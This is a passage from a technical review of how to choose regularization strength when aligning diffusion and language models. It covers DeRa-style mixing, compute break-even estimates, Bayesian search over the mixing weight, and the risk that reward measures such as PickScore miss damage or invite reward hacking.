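They expected the stronger regularization to help with mathematics, because alignment training often damages skills that the reference model already has. The retrained model confirmed this:

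| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 36.5% | 43.6% | 59.8% |
| Original, β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.7% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| Retrained, β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.0% | 54.7% | 61.6% |

Doubling β recovered 73% of the loss in mathematics and kept 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA. The retrained model's higher average comes entirely from GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, the model averages about 0.7 points below the original.

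This is a useful success, but only part of it tests DeRa. The sweep over λ correctly predicted that MT-Bench would barely change. The researchers found the improvement in mathematics because they knew what alignment training tends to damage, and they don't report a DeRa sweep on GSM8K. A developer who had chosen the λ with the highest MT-Bench score would have kept β = 0.1 and missed the better compromise. The experiment also included only one retrained model, so it can't show whether DeRa ranks several strengths correctly.

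The Qwen results described earlier show that a method can rank strengths correctly but badly misjudge the size of the improvement. At the lower learning rate, DeRa and retraining both favored halving β, but the improvement on Arena-Hard was about ten times larger with DeRa. At the higher learning rate, DeRa also got the direction of the change wrong. A developer who plans to retrain should therefore use DeRa's scores only to choose candidates, and not expect the retrained models to match them.

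### Net savings

A sweep over N strengths takes N training runs. Manujith and colleagues calculate that using one anchor instead saves 1 − 1/N of those runs, which is right if the developer keeps using the mixture. Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find promising strengths and retraining only at those, so that the developer can run a single model instead of the mixture. Retraining m models reduces the saving to 1 − (1 + m)/N, which is 1 − 2/N for one retrained model.

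| Strengths in the sweep | Anchor only | Anchor and one retrained model | Anchor and two retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 70% |

If the anchor's own strength turns out to be best, no retraining is needed and the first column applies. The last column is more realistic when the top candidates are too close to tell apart using the imitations.

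For the six-strength SDXL sweep, training an anchor and retraining one model takes 672 GPU-hours instead of 2,016. Sampling from five imitations and two trained models on 500 prompts each takes 600,000 forward passes, compared with 300,000 for six trained models. The extra passes reduce the saving by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### When retraining is cheaper than running two models

A developer who keeps the mixture avoids the second training run but pays for it gradually, because every output requires both models. If a training run costs T and the second model adds c to the cost of each output, retraining becomes cheaper after

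n = T/c

outputs. For SDXL, the second model adds 100 forward passes to an image made in 50 steps with guidance. A full-length training run takes the equivalent of about 30.7 million passes, so the break-even point is about 307,000 images.

Published operation counts give similar results. *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024) reports 149.4 trillion multiply-accumulate operations for an SDXL image made in 25 steps. Each counts as two operations, so an image made in 50 steps takes about 5.98 × 10¹⁴ operations. The 1.89 × 10²⁰ operations that Manujith and colleagues estimate for one training run would therefore be enough to make about 316,000 images.

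*Joint Model Assignment and Resource Allocation for Cost-Effective Mobile Generative Services* (2024) gives 338 trillion operations for 25 steps, which lowers the break-even point to 279,000 images. A third count, in *Attention-Driven Training-Free Efficiency Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2024), is half as large, at 6.7 trillion per step, but its formula for attention counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation. Doubling the count gives a break-even point of 282,000 images.

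These counts also help check the training estimate. At 5.98 × 10¹² operations per forward pass, 30.7 million passes take 1.84 × 10²⁰ operations, within 3% of the estimate by Manujith and colleagues. Their assumption that the GPUs ran at half of peak speed is therefore plausible if training used all 30,000 permitted steps at full resolution.

Developers pay for GPU time, though, and by that measure the break-even point comes sooner, apparently because generating images uses the GPU less efficiently than training does. *aMUSEd* (2024) reports that an A100 takes 18.47 seconds to make eight SDXL images in 20 steps, or about 5.8 seconds per image at 50 steps. At that rate, a training run of 336 GPU-hours (1.21 million GPU-seconds) takes as long as generating about 210,000 images. *Progressive Knowledge Distillation Of Stable Diffusion XL Using Layer Level Loss* (2024) reports 3.135 seconds for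 one image in 25 steps, which gives 193,000 images when scaled to 50 steps.

The break-even point is roughly 200,000 images, which would take 20 days for a service that generates 10,000 images a day and more than five years for someone who generates 100 a day. Manujith and colleagues say that the compute needed to run two models is "always smaller" than that of a full sweep, but this holds only up to about a million images. By then, the extra sampling would have used as much compute as the anchor saves by avoiding five of the six runs in their sweep.

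The same calculation works for language models. By the earlier counts, DPO takes 8N operations per training token for a model with N parameters, and running a second model adds 2N per generated token. Retraining therefore takes fewer operations once the service has generated four times as many tokens as the model saw in training. For 60,000 pairs of 1,000 tokens, the break-even point is 240 million generated tokens, or 480,000 responses of 500 tokens. In GPU time it would again come sooner, since generating text one token at a time uses the hardware inefficiently. The second model also takes up memory for as long as the service runs.

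### Searching over the mixing weight

Once the anchor exists, a developer still has to decide which values of λ to test. Manujith and colleagues propose Bayesian optimization, a way to find the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. Here the function is the average reward at each λ between 0 and 1. The search has five steps:

1. Choose a few values of λ at random, generate a batch of images at each and compute the average reward.
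2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model assumes that nearby values of λ have similar rewards, and gives an estimate μ and an uncertainty τ for every λ.
3. Find the λ with the greatest expected improvement over the best average so far.
4. Generate and score a batch at that λ, then fit the model again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out, and return the λ with the highest average.

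If f is the best average so far and z = (μ − f)/τ, the expected improvement is

(μ − f)·Φ(z) + τ·φ(z)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. The first term favors values of λ with a high estimate, and the second favors values about which little is known. Suppose that f is 0.2312. A λ with an estimate of 0.2313 and an uncertainty of 0.0001 has an expected improvement of 0.000108. A λ with a lower estimate of 0.2310 but an uncertainty of 0.0005 has an expected improvement of 0.000115, so the search would try it first.

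Manujith and colleagues demonstrate the search in one run, with an SDXL anchor at β = 500, and leave further work on it for the future. The search would save little compute when automatic measures score the images, because a simple grid of 20 evenly spaced λ values on 500 prompts takes 2 million forward passes, or about 6.5% of one training run. It would be more useful if people judged the images, because each additional λ value would take more of their time.

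The last step also has a weakness, because the highest of several noisy averages is likely to be an overestimate, for the same reason that the winner's score in best-of-n is too high. Choosing the peak of the fitted curve would be safer, since the curve combines evidence from neighboring values of λ. Using the same prompts and starting noise at every λ should also reduce random differences between batches.

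### Choosing the evaluation measure

In theory, a search that maximizes the anchor's training reward would return the largest λ allowed, because that reward never falls as regularization weakens. The search therefore needs a measure that can detect damage the training reward misses.

PickScore is not independent enough to evaluate the DeRaDiff models. Manujith and colleagues aligned them on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between pairs of images, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) notes that PickScore was trained on the same dataset. The models and PickScore may therefore share mistakes. For example, the dataset contains many sexual or otherwise unsafe prompts, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* warns that training on PickScore may make a model produce such images even when nobody asks for them. A search guided by PickScore could favor that behavior. PickScore did fall at β = 500, so it can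 detect severe damage, but it may miss milder damage.

HPS v2 and PickScore come from different sets of human choices, but they measure much the same thing. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups HPS and PickScore together as measures of aesthetics and human preference, separate from measures of how well an image matches its prompt. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between measures of different kinds.

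CLIP belongs to the second group, but it distinguishes poorly between similar images. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) shows that CLIP and a later version of HPS give nearly equal scores to different images for the same prompt. Training that amplifies these tiny differences leads to reward hacking. Choosing λ based on a difference in the fourth decimal place carries a milder form of the same risk.

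Different measures can favor different settings. Of the two *Flow-GRPO* models trained on PickScore, the one without a KL penalty had a higher PickScore but a lower ImageReward, so a developer who looked only at the training score would drop the penalty. In a comparison in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a model trained on several rewards with DiffusionNFT beat both models on both measures, so improving one score doesn't always require lowering the other.

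Even a very accurate reward can miss the relevant damage. In the experiment where PaLM 2 rewrote arguments as prose, the reward model scored 0.986 out of 1 at separating texts with invented claims from texts without them. A search guided by that reward would have missed the word-for-word copying at λ = 5, but a simple fluency check would have found it. For their summarization tests, Liu and colleagues used a separate judge and randomly swapped the order of the two summaries so that position wouldn't affect the result.

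The comparison should also include the unaligned reference model. *GARDO* (2025) counts a model as reward hacking if its true reward falls below the reference model's. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model's score without extra training. If the aligned model at the chosen λ doesn't score higher than the reference model on an independent measure, the developer has no good reason to use the aligned model.

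Human raters should make the final comparison where possible, since *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes reward scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. This is practical for two or three finalists if the differences between them are large enough to matter. Detecting a 55% preference at the usual 5% significance level takes about 400 comparisons, and detecting a 51% preference takes nearly 10,000. Detecting a difference as small as the PickScore gap between the retrained models at β = 1,000 and β = 2,000 would take about 150,000, so a developer could reasonably choose either one.
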